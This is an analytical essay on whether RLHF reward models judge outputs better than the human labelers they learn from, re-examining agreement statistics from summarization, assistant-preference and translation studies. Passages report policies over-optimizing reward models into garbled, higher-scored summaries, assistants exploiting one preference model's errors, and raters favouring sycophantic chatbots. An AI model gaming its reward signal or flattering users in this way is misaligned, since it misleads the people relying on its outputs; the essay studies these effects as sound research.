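Even the rates within the table may not come from the same pairs. Labelers agreed with researchers 9.1 points more often than with other labelers, a difference more than three times its error. Researchers agreed with each other only 73.4% of the time, less often than we would expect if the difference arose because they judge more carefully.

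A short calculation shows the conflict. For each pair, let a group's lean be the share of its members who choose output A minus the share who choose output B. If people choose independently, doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the average product of the two leans. This average is 0.372 for two labelers, 0.468 for two researchers and 0.554 for one of each. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the mixed figure cannot exceed the product of the other two, but the square is 0.307 and the product is 0.174. To agree with labelers this often, researchers would have to agree with each other at least 91% of the time.

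Sampling error may explain some of this, but the rates probably also come from partly different pairs or different labelers. That makes a lead of 0.3 points even harder to interpret than its standard error indicates.

Stiennon and colleagues claimed only that the larger reward model agrees with labelers about as much as other labelers do, and that a panel does better. In their discussion of model size, they wrote that the model "begins approaching the accuracy of a single human".

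### Stronger summarizers and news articles

The researchers repeated the labeler and panel comparisons on three more sets of summaries. The first came from a larger summarizer with 6.7 billion parameters. The second came from a summarizer of the same size that had been trained with reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. The third consisted of summaries of news articles, which the reward model had never trained on. The figures below are for the 6.7B reward model.

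| Summaries | Labeler with labeler | Model with labeler | Labeler with panel | Model with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, larger summarizer | 70.8% ± 2.6% | 69.7% ± 1.1% | 73.1% ± 2.9% | 77.8% ± 10.0% |
| Reddit, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9% | 62.3% ± 2.1% | 66.0% ± 7.6% | 75.0% ± 9.8% |
| News articles | 66.9% ± 4.3% | 66.5% ± 1.3% | 74.5% ± 6.8% | 80.0% ± 6.1% |

The model agreed with the panel more often than the labeler did on all three sets, by 4.7, 9.0 and 5.5 points. These are the larger model's biggest leads over a labeler in the study, but also its least reliable. The error is about 9 points for news articles and above 10 for the other two sets.

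Judging by the percentages, the panel results rest on little data. On the news articles, every automatic judge's rate of agreement with the panel is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 comparisons. The same reasoning suggests 20 for the summarizer trained with reinforcement learning and 18 for the larger summarizer before that training. Samples this small can easily produce strange results. On news articles, the smaller reward model agreed with the panel 82.5% of the time, one comparison more than the larger model. On the summaries written after reinforcement learning, picking the longer summary matched the panel 80% of the time, more often than either reward model did.

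The panel comparison also gives the model a slight advantage. The labeler's own vote was excluded from the panel they were compared with, so that panel was one vote smaller than the model's. Smaller panels are usually noisier and harder to match. All panels had at least three members, but losing one vote matters more in a panel of four than in a panel of 20.

The four sets can be combined by weighting each difference by its precision and again treating the errors as independent. On average, the larger model agreed with labelers 0.7 ± 1.7 points more often than another labeler did, and with panels 0.8 ± 3.5 points more often than a labeler did. But the panel agreed with a labeler outside it 3.9 ± 1.9 points more often than the model did, and was ahead on every set. The larger model was therefore about as good a judge as one labeler, but probably had not matched the labelers' majority.

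Summaries written after reinforcement learning were harder for all judges to tell apart. Labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, and the larger model did about as well. ROUGE had agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the earlier models, but fell to 49.9% on these, no better than guessing.

The paper's main text gives the wrong figure for the smaller reward model's agreement with labelers on news articles. It gives 62.4%, which is the agreement rate for always picking the longer summary. The correct figure, in the appendix, is 64.8% ± 1.4%. The smaller reward model was therefore only about 2 percentage points better at predicting labelers' choices on news articles than a rule that ignores the summaries' content.

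### What the researcher comparison can miss

Because the labelers were trained, matching them is more impressive than matching untrained crowdworkers would be. But the training also taught the labelers the researchers' preferences, so a model can agree with the researchers simply by copying the labelers' majority view.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a later study of Reddit summaries, shows that the two standards, agreement with the researchers and agreement with most labelers, can be almost the same. Seventeen trained annotators each compared summaries of the same ten posts. They agreed with the researchers 81.0% of the time and with each other 70% of the time. By the formula for the highest possible agreement with a random labeler, nobody could have agreed with them more than 81.6% of the time. The researchers almost reached that limit, so they must have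 sided with the majority on nearly every pair, though ten posts is a very small sample.

The handling of ties may have slightly lowered the model's measured agreement relative to the labelers'. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between labelers and researchers, they left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. A reward model almost never gives two summaries the same score, so it ranks one higher even when they are about equally good. If all the paper's agreement tables follow the same rule, labelers could skip some of the hardest pairs while the model could not.

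### Edited summaries and the bias toward length

One test in the study comes closer to having known correct answers. The researchers asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. The reward models and other labelers then chose between the original and edited versions, and these labelers did not know which version was edited. Most edits presumably improved the summary, so a good judge should usually prefer the edited version.

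In the main text, the smaller model preferred the edit 79.4% of the time, the larger model 82.8% and labelers 84.1%. The appendix gives slightly different figures of 81.2%, 83.7% and 85.6%. These are more useful because they separate edits that lengthened a summary from edits that shortened it.

| Effect of the edit | 1.3B model prefers edit | 6.7B model prefers edit | Labeler prefers edit |
|---|---|---|---|
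| Longer summary | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Shorter summary | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| All edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The larger model did as well as a labeler on edits that lengthened the summary, but about 10 points worse on edits that shortened it. This weakness mostly doesn't show in the overall average, because about three-quarters of the edits added length. The paper gives no standard errors for these rates.

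Labelers also chose the edit less often when it made the summary shorter, so the model may have learned some of its bias from them. But copying the majority does not easily explain why the bias is so large. If most labelers recognize an improvement, a model that has learned the majority's choice should prefer it every time, while some individual labelers will miss it. Such a model would usually score higher than a labeler on this test, but Stiennon and colleagues' model scored lower. The most likely explanation is that it relied too heavily on length, which is easy to detect and often accompanies better coverage of the post.

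The bias is weaker in ordinary comparisons. On pairs from the larger summarizer, the larger reward model picked the longer summary 60.3% ± 1.1% of the time, compared with 56.9% ± 0.6% for labelers. Some of that difference is expected from removing random errors, because a model that always follows the majority exaggerates any slight tendency the majority has. On pairs from the small summarizer, the model and the labelers both picked the longer summary about 54% of the time.

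Other artificial tests gave mixed results. The larger model preferred the original summary 97.4% of the time over a version in which the people had swapped roles, so its scores depended on who did what. But it preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

The researchers also added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model preferred the version with the question about 66% of the time, and the larger one about 26%. The training data consisted largely of posts about relationships, and including such a question in their summaries would often have been right. The smaller model had apparently learned a feature that worked on most posts and applied it to posts where it didn't work.

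Weaknesses like these become more serious once a summarizer trains against the reward model. The summarizers learned to write longer summaries, close to the 48-token limit (a token is a word or part of one). After a statistical correction for length, labelers preferred the larger summarizer's output to the human-written summaries around 65% of the time, about 5 points less than before the correction.

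In another experiment, the researchers trained summarizers to maximize the scores of an earlier reward model, with different limits on how far each summarizer could move from its starting point. A little training improved the summaries. With much more, labelers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. At that extreme, a summary of a post about a broken fridge contained the phrase "stubbornly postponees", about the landlord's delay in repairing it, and ended with "pls halp". Any labeler would have judged that text better than the model did. A reward model that agrees with labelers on ordinary summaries is not guaranteed to judge well when a summarizer has optimized its text for a high score.

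### More labels or cleaner labels

If a reward model improves on its labelers by averaging out their mistakes, the amount and quality of the labels should matter. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8 points. If the same trend held on the summaries the panel judged, which is far from certain, the panel's pooled lead of 3.9 points over the larger reward model would equal the gain from three to four doublings of data or about two doublings of model size.

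Model size also matters for judges that do not learn from labelers' comparisons in this way. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports how often three versions of Google's language model PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences about summaries. The smallest agreed 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. These rates are not comparable with the reward models' rates, because the pairs may differ in difficulty. But they suggest that larger language models can have some useful judgment about summaries before any reward model training.

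Combining several people's labels improves them less than one might expect. Taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but agreement would have reached about 81% if the labelers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent. The labelers therefore tended to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons. Some of these shared disagreements must be systematic errors, and others are probably cases where the researcher was wrong and all the labelers were right.

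With the same total number of labels, labeling each pair three times would also have left a third as many pairs. Based on the measured trend, the smaller dataset would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, before counting any benefit from the cleaner labels.

Removing less reliable labels did not help either. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model did better with them than without them. Leaving out labelers who often disagreed with the researchers also brought no improvement. Both results are consistent with the idea that training averages labels across similar pairs. Labels from someone who is right 65% of the time still tend to move that average toward the correct answer, so discarding them loses information. The results would probably be different for labels that were wrong more often than right.

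### A later analysis of the released comparisons

One of the paper's reviewers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked for more analysis of how the quality and diversity of the training pairs affect the reward model (NeurIPS, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, 2020). OpenAI released its comparisons publicly, and Gooding and Mansoor used them to study one part of that question, the effect of disagreement between labelers (*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

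Gooding and Mansoor started with pairs of summaries that more than one labeler had judged. Twenty-two people split evenly on two summaries of a post about whether to revisit childhood places on a US road trip, while another 22 all chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. They built four training sets of 2,000 examples each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on the same 1,267 comparisons.

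The model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst, as the theory predicts, since a label on an evenly split pair is close to a coin flip. The model trained on the balanced spread was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs. Gooding and Mansoor argue that when everyone agrees on a pair, the two summaries often differ in obvious ways, such as one being ungrammatical, so a model learns little from them about closer comparisons.

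They also compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The model trained on the balanced spread was better at recognizing whether a summary had selected the important content, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.51 for the model trained on high-agreement pairs. The high-agreement model was better at recognizing whether a summary matched the facts in the article, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35.

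The choice of which pairs to keep changed what the model learned to reward as well as its accuracy. The model that best predicted labelers' choices was much worse at tracking the experts' ratings of factual consistency. One experiment with 2,000 examples per set cannot establish how general this is, but it is a reason for caution about judging a reward model only by its agreement with labelers.

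## The assistant-preference studies

Chatbot replies are harder to judge than summaries, which anyone can check against the original post. A reply can be about anything, and the labeler often doesn't know the answer. Two 2022 projects, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, trained reward models on choices between such replies, but they managed their labelers very differently.

### Crowdworkers with their own idea of helpful

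Bai and colleagues collected two datasets. For the first, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. For the second, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant into harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply. For most of the paper's results, the researchers trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on about 140,000 of these comparisons.

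The preferences in the two datasets conflict, since the reply that helps most with planning a bank robbery is also the more harmful one. A model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. A model can therefore predict one set of choices well and still judge poorly by another standard.

The researchers selected crowdworkers by how they wrote. About 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But the crowd was small, so a model that averages its choices learns the majority view of a few people.

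Crowdworkers marked how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. This makes the 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers look worse, because many of the closest comparisons had already been removed. The researchers themselves called the agreement poor compared with similar projects.

### A small lead on 320 comparisons

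On about 320 comparisons from the test data, the largest preference model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. At this sample size, an agreement rate of 63% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

The standard error of the model's lead depends on how often the model and the crowdworker chose differently, because when they chose the same response, both agreed or both disagreed with the researcher. The model agreed with crowdworkers more often than either agreed with researchers, so it differed from the crowdworkers on fewer than 37% of the pairs, or at most about 118. If each pair had one researcher's label, the standard error is at most 3.4 points. At that maximum, the lead would have to be nearly 7 points to reach twice its standard error, and "slightly" presumably means much less than that.

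If the model did nothing except average out random errors, the size of its lead would depend on how often crowdworkers agree with one another. A later relabeling of some of Anthropic's data gives a rough idea of that rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 of the pairs, with two people on each pair and "no preference" as a third option. The two gave the same answer 59% of the time and chose opposite replies 19% of the time. About a fifth of all answers were "no preference". These figures imply that when both people stated a preference, they agreed about 72% of the time.

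If Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with one another as often as the students did, and every pair of responses split them to the same degree, a model that always matched their majority would have agreed with the researchers about 70% of the time, 7 points more than a single crowdworker. A sample of 320 comparisons would have been barely large enough to detect even that difference. The students are only a stand-in for the crowdworkers, but the estimate suggests that averaging the crowdworkers' judgments could more than account for a slight lead.

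Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was poor. The preference model's accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' choices was several points lower on these comparisons than on the full test set. If the pairs were harder than usual, both the model and the crowdworkers would have agreed with the researchers less often, and the model's lead might be roughly accurate. But the sample may instead have contained more careless labels than usual, which would lower the crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers without affecting the model's, and so exaggerate the model's lead.

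### The test that researchers wrote

The same paper makes a second comparison with people, where the gap is much wider. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The Anthropic team had written pairs of replies to test for these qualities, with one reply in each pair marked as better. The preference model picked the better reply 86% of the time. Google's PaLM project had reported a mean human score of 75% on the test, so Bai and colleagues described their model as "in a sense" well above mean human accuracy.

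The people who scored 75% were not the model's labelers, so the 11-point gap can't show that the model judged better than its labelers did. The labelers were Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had chosen between thousands of replies and had read an instruction that "lying isn't helpful", which is close to what the test rewards. They might have scored higher or lower than 75%. The model also had help from an earlier stage of training on preference data that did not come from crowdworkers.

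Suppose, though, that the crowdworkers would have scored 75% too. If three people are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. With five people, it is right 90% of the time. People's mistakes are never quite independent, so a real panel would need more members to do as well. Even so, the model could score 86% without any information that the crowdworkers lacked.

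The model chose the researchers' answer 86% of the time on this test but only slightly more than 63% of the time on the 320 comparisons. Much of the difference is probably because the researchers wrote the test pairs so that one reply would be better, while the 320 comparisons were between replies from similar language models. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell further when both replies already had high scores.

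The 86% better supports the more modest conclusion that labels from people who often disagreed with the researchers still taught the models something close to the researchers' standard, at least on clear cases. The preference models did much better on this test than language models that had never trained on the crowdworkers' choices.

### Three confident mistakes

The preference model was wrong but very confident on three of the test pairs. In each, the better reply admitted ignorance, and the worse one looked thorough but contained misleading information. The election example was the worst of the three. Its polished reply gave the wrong number of electors and opened by claiming to come from a Google search.

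These look like systematic errors. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a large difference in scores predicts that nearly all labelers would choose the higher-scoring reply. Such predictions were fairly accurate on ordinary test data. If they were accurate here too, most crowdworkers would have made the same mistake, and a larger panel would have made it more reliably. Perhaps this is because someone who doesn't check the facts sees one reply that answers the question and another that doesn't.

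But the model's scores are weak evidence of what crowdworkers would choose here, because people wrote the replies in the election example and the model had trained only on machine-written ones. Large assistants also scored better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, after training against the preference models, which suggests that crowdworkers' choices did not always favor falsehood. The direct test would be to show the three pairs to crowdworkers and count how many choose the polished reply.

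Another of the paper's experiments can detect some of a preference model's mistakes without an answer key. The researchers split the data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant to earn high scores from the first model and tracked the scores it got from the second. The two models' scores largely matched up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the assistant's replies higher than the second did, so the assistant had begun to exploit errors that only the first model had. The method would miss a preference for polished falsehoods if both models had learned it from their halves of the data, because their scores would still match.

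### Screened labelers at OpenAI

OpenAI's team was more hands-on. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a test of how well they noticed harmful outputs and the preferences of different groups. It then worked closely with them, as the summarization team had done with its own labelers. Labelers ranked four to nine replies at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

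These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the separate group that produced no training data, a difference of 4.7 ± 2.0 points. The separate group came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, so one might have expected its members to agree less often. The result is only weak evidence against screening, because the two groups may have judged different pairs.

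To test whether a reward model learns only the preferences of its own labelers, the team split the labelers into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models correctly predicted 72.4% ± 0.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6% ± 0.9% of those made by labelers in the left-out group.

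The 69.6% is better compared with the original labelers' agreement with one another, 72.6%, than with the 77.3%. The paper uses "held-out" for both the 69.6% and the 77.3%, but the groups left out for the 69.6% appear to have come from the original team of labelers, while the 77.3% comes from people OpenAI hired separately. The model roughly matched the original labelers' agreement rate on labelers it had learned from (0.2 ± 1.6 points lower) and was 3.0 ± 1.7 points lower on labelers it had not learned from. The comparison on new labelers is fairer, because a labeler who predicts a colleague's choice has not trained on that colleague's earlier choices. It suggests that the model did worse than the labelers, but the gap is not large enough to rule out chance.

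The drop of 2.8 ± 1.0 points between the two groups is clearer, and it means the models had learned something particular to their own labelers, even with around 30 of them to average over. The models also fell well short of matching the majority's choices. When labelers agree with one another 72.6% of the time, a judge could agree with a random labeler about 84% of the time, according to the formula for the highest possible agreement.

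All of these rates compare a model with labelers, so they can't show whether the model was right when most labelers were wrong. Predicting what labelers will choose is an easier task, and the result there was much the same as in the summarization study, where the larger reward model was about as good as one labeler.

### Later comparisons with experts

A better test would score a trained model and individual annotators against the same experts or the same panel, but recent studies that do this are rare. Many papers compare people with a language model that was only prompted to act as a judge. Such a model has not learned from the annotators' labels, so these comparisons can't show what happens to the annotators' mistakes in training. Lambert describes a newer type of training that rewards answers a program can check. The growth of such methods may be one reason few researchers have returned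 to the question.

The closest recent study comes from machine translation, where researchers score translations with automatic "metrics". Many of the best metrics are neural networks trained on people's ratings, which makes them very similar to reward models. *Remedy* (2025) describes a metric that is a reward model, trained on human preferences between translations.

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, used test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which several groups of people had rated the same translations. They took as the reference the ratings of experienced annotators who followed a detailed protocol called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), and scored the automatic metrics and the remaining raters against it. No rater belonged to more than one group, because overlap would have inflated the human scores.

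The table shows how often each judge ranked two translations of the same passage in the same order as the reference. A tie is a possible answer, so guessing does not give 50% agreement. Each human figure comes from a different group of annotators who followed the MQM protocol.

| Test set | Expert annotators | A leading trained metric |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2020 | 58.9%, 56.8% | 51.7% |
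| Chinese to English, 2020 | 55.7%, 52.8% | 50.6% |
| English to German, 2022 | 61.1%, 55.6% | 59.3% |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 47.6%, 47.1% | 48.4% |
| English to German, 2023 | 58.4%, 57.7%, 46.7% | 62.5% |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 52.9%, 51.7% | 54.6% |

The metrics did worse than the experts on the 2020 sets and better on the 2023 sets. On the last three sets in the table, the metric's lead over every group of experts was statistically significant. Neither of the 2022 assistant studies has a result this strong.

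Proietti and colleagues nevertheless argue that it is too early to claim human parity. Their measure may favor metrics over people because metrics give finely graded scores, while people use a limited number of grades. People did better when the researchers scored the judges on ranking whole translation systems instead of single passages. On the 2023 Chinese-to-English set, the two expert groups scored 95.5% and 95.2%, compared with 91.2% for the metric that had beaten them on passages.

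The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart by style. On the 2024 set, a metric that measured only fluency ranked systems about as well as human annotators who used a simpler protocol than MQM. On a good test, a metric that doesn't measure accuracy should not match those annotators.

Their last doubt also came up in the researcher comparison. A metric that outscores an expert may be a better judge, or it may have learned the habits of the particular people who supplied the reference. Proietti and colleagues mention another team that reached exceptionally high agreement by tuning its metric to the raters. When Proietti and colleagues repeated their own analysis with other annotators as the reference, the pattern held. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one group's quirks, but it does not rule out errors that professional annotators share.

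In other areas, the trained models have not caught up with the human labelers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on experts' choices between long research reports. For each question, the model writes a list of scoring criteria that are used to choose between the reports. Sixteen experts labeled 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts on each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, while the trained system matched the labels on 65.7% of pairs held out from training.

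The paper repeats the mistake of treating agreement between experts, here 71.4%, as a practical upper bound. It concludes that the system has closed most of the gap and that mainly ambiguous pairs remain. But if experts agree with one another 71.4% of the time, a judge could agree with them about 83% of the time. The system matched the labels almost 6 points less often than one expert matched another, and it may have had much more left to learn than the paper suggests.

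*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) reports a smaller gap between human annotators and a reward model that checks whether a piece of writing meets detailed requirements. The annotators scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than the model on all three measures.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models trained on professional writers' edits to AI-generated paragraphs. Nine other writers then ranked new passages, with three writers ranking each set. The chosen model agreed with the majority of the three more often than with an individual writer. Any judge that agrees with the majority more than half the time will do the same, so this result doesn't show on its own that the model was a better judge than a writer. That would also require knowing how often a writer agrees with a panel of other writers.

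The same paper illustrates how much a model's score depends on whose preferences serve as the standard. Measured against expert judgments, the model was the best judge in the study. It was right on 74.3% of comparisons averaged over all five datasets, four of which used expert judgments. On the fifth, which used choices by the general public, it scored 51.0%, barely better than guessing.

### Whether labelers have stable preferences

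A reward model can average out labelers' mistakes only if their underlying preferences are stable. One way to check is to ask people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of them. The rate was 58.6% when their first preference had been slight and 74% otherwise. The samples are small, and the overall rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

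This kind of inconsistency need not be a problem for reward models if people have steady preferences and their answers vary randomly around them. The earlier formula then applies to two answers from one person as well as it does to answers from two people. If a person repeats a choice 68% of the time, a model could at best predict their choices correctly about 80% of the time. The model could therefore be a better guide to what that person usually prefers than their own second answer.

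The students who relabeled Anthropic's data were not very consistent either. They judged each pair once by comparing the replies and, at another time, by rating each reply on its own. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that a student gave the same answer both times in 60% of cases and reversed it in 12%. Two different students contradicted each other in 19% of cases, so much of what looks like disagreement between people may be inconsistency within one person. Dsouza and Kovatchev interpret the result as a sign that the two formats may measure slightly different things.

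They also found that students disagreed on mostly different pairs in the two formats. With only two students judging each pair, whether they disagree is partly luck, so the overlap would be low even if some pairs were much harder than others. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that disagreements come from passing lapses rather than from the pairs themselves, which would be encouraging.

People can also fail to notice when someone changes their answer, which psychologists call choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not detect that their preferences had been swapped, and that reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard measures of their performance. This is good news if the models averaged out the swaps, but less so if the measures don't distinguish sound labels from damaged ones.

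Inconsistency that leans in one direction is a more serious problem. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two datasets where people had scored replies or prompts on 100-point scales. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems harmfulness scores of 100 and 0. Such swings extended beyond a few careless people. When annotators rated pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

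The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. If inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, averaging their ratings with everyone else's will not remove that bias.

The most consistent annotators might look strict partly because they use only one end of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A flipped verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models. They accept that choosing between two concrete replies can be easier than scoring an abstract quality such as harmfulness, and that many choices between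 replies that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

Even a very large collection of choices does not show how much of the disagreement is noise. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by the research-recruitment company Prolific, covers more than 50,000 decisive votes between chatbots. Prolific's trained predictors correctly predicted a person's choice only about 66% of the time, and extra information about the person barely helped. Prolific does not claim that the rest is noise. People might have chosen differently if asked again, or they might have real preferences that the predictors failed to capture. Prolific has not yet run the repeat study that could separate these explanations.

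Prolific did find one small preference that looks systematic. After it adjusted for which chatbots were better overall, people still slightly favored the more sycophantic one, meaning the one that flattered or agreed with them more. If two chatbots were otherwise equal and differed in sycophancy by a typical amount, the more sycophantic one would get about 53 votes in 100. A reward model that perfectly copied the majority would choose it every time.

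## Statistical tests when no correct answer is known

The summarization and assistant studies report how often judges agree, but not how often they are right. Under certain assumptions, agreement rates are enough to estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. The estimates may be wrong if the assumptions are false, but the assumptions also imply predictions that can be checked against the published numbers.

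### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, that each labeler finds it with the same probability p on every pair, and that labelers make mistakes independently. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Define a judge's edge as twice the judge's accuracy minus 1. Someone who guesses has an edge of 0, and a flawless judge has an edge of 1. Under these assumptions, doubling the agreement rate of any two judges and subtracting 1 gives the product of their edges. Two labelers have the same edge, so it must be √(2A − 1), and

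p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The equation has a second solution below 50%, in which labelers are usually wrong and agree because they make the same wrong choice. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so one also has to assume that labelers do better than guessing.

On the summaries from OpenAI's small summarizer, labelers agreed with one another 68.6% of the time, which implies an edge (twice the accuracy minus one) of 0.61 and an accuracy of 80.5%. The larger reward model agreed with labelers 70.8% of the time, so the product of its edge and theirs is 0.416. Dividing by 0.61 gives the model an edge of 0.68 and an accuracy of about 84%. On this estimate, the model is 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the labelers.

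The estimated gap in accuracy is 3.6 points with a standard error of 4.2, so the data are consistent with no gap. The standard errors on the two agreement rates translate to 1.4 points on the labelers' accuracy and 3.3 points on the model's. The error on the gap is as large as 4.2 points because a higher labeler agreement rate would raise the labelers' estimated accuracy and lower the model's. If the true labeler agreement rate were 70.8%, which is 1.3 standard errors above the measured rate, the gap would be zero. Converting agreement to accuracy also adds no evidence, since the gap is as uncertain, relative to its size, as the lead of 2.2 ± 2.5 points in agreement from which it was calculated.

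### Checking the assumptions

The same assumptions predict other agreement rates in the summarization study. If three labelers are each right 80.5% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time and should agree with a fourth labeler 74.4% of the time, which is the rate Stiennon and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because some of their panels may have had more than three members, and the majority of a five-member panel should agree with another labeler 77.2% of the time.

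The predictions do worse for researchers. The researchers agreed with each other 73.4% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 84.2%.

| Judges compared | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler and panel of three | 74.4% | 74.4% ± 2.0% |
| Larger model and panel of three | 77.3% | 72.5% ± 3.8% |
| Researcher and labeler | 70.9% | 77.7% ± 2.1% |
| Researcher and panel of three | 77.4% | 84.4% ± 3.3% |
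| Researcher and larger model | 73.3% | 78.0% ± 3.9% |
| Researcher and smaller model | 67.7% | 72.2% ± 4.5% |

Everyone agreed with the researchers more often than predicted. For labelers, the excess was 6.8 points, with an error of 2.9 points including the prediction's uncertainty.

Calculating the researchers' accuracy instead from their agreement with labelers gives 95.4%. The last three predictions then become 86.4%, 81.0% and 73.5%, all within one standard error of the observed rates. The misfit therefore comes from one rate, the researchers' agreement with each other, which is far below the 91% that the other rates require.

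Differences in difficulty could explain the misfit if the pairs that two researchers judged were harder than the pairs that a researcher and a labeler judged. If everyone judged the same pairs, the Cauchy-Schwarz limit applies however much difficulty varies. For judges drawn from large groups, it caps agreement between researchers and labelers at 70.9%. Across the project, the researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% on the hardest kinds of comparison to about 80% on the easiest, excluding comparisons they had discussed.

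Shared training alone doesn't explain it either. Teaching labelers to judge like researchers makes them agree more with researchers, but also with one another. The explanation would have to involve something more direct, such as a labeler and a researcher discussing a particular pair before they chose.

Alternatively, the researchers may have applied different standards. Labelers who learn from two researchers may adopt a standard between theirs, and so agree with each researcher more often than the researchers agree with each other. If only two researchers had supplied the judgments, and each had been perfectly consistent, the limit would rise from 70.9% to 76.1%, which is within one standard error of the observed rate. If the researchers' standards did differ, some pairs have no single correct answer, and it is unclear what the estimated accuracies measure.

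The assumptions fit better on the training data. Labelers there agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with researchers at the same rate on a subset with enough shared labels. If both groups are right 83.2% of the time, the majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher 78.2% of the time, and the observed rate was 77%. The earlier prediction of 81% was based on the researcher always being right, so the researchers' own random errors, rather than errors that labelers share, may account for most of the gap between 81% and 77%.

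A good fit still doesn't show that labelers lack shared errors. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the pairs were traps that fooled 70% of labelers, the inversion gives badly wrong answers:

| Judge | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A labeler | 74.1% | 66% |
| Majority copy | 99.8% | 80% |
| Flawless model | 83.2% | 100% |

The formula treats the labelers' shared judgment as the truth. The 84% for OpenAI's reward model is therefore better understood as an estimate of how often the model matches that judgment, which may be wrong.

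### Bounds on accuracy

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* does not assume that accuracy is fixed. It derives an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, rather than estimating either accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Suppose two annotators each have accuracy p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right at least p² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate A is at least p², which puts a ceiling of √A on p. Under this assumption, labelers who agree 68.6% of the time are at most 82.8% accurate.

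With two options, the model's agreement rate with the panel is a floor on the model's accuracy if the model is right on at least half of the items the panel gets wrong. Take the panel and the model as the two judges in an example from the paper. The panel is right on 70% of items, and the model is right on 80% of those and on 60% of the rest. The model's accuracy is therefore 56% + 18% = 74%. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 56% + 12% = 68% of the time, below the model's accuracy.

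If the model is instead right on only 40% of the panel's mistakes, perhaps because it has learned the same systematic errors, the two numbers are reversed. The model agrees with the panel 74% of the time but is right only 68% of the time, so the agreement rate, which was supposed to be a lower bound on accuracy, is 6 points too high.

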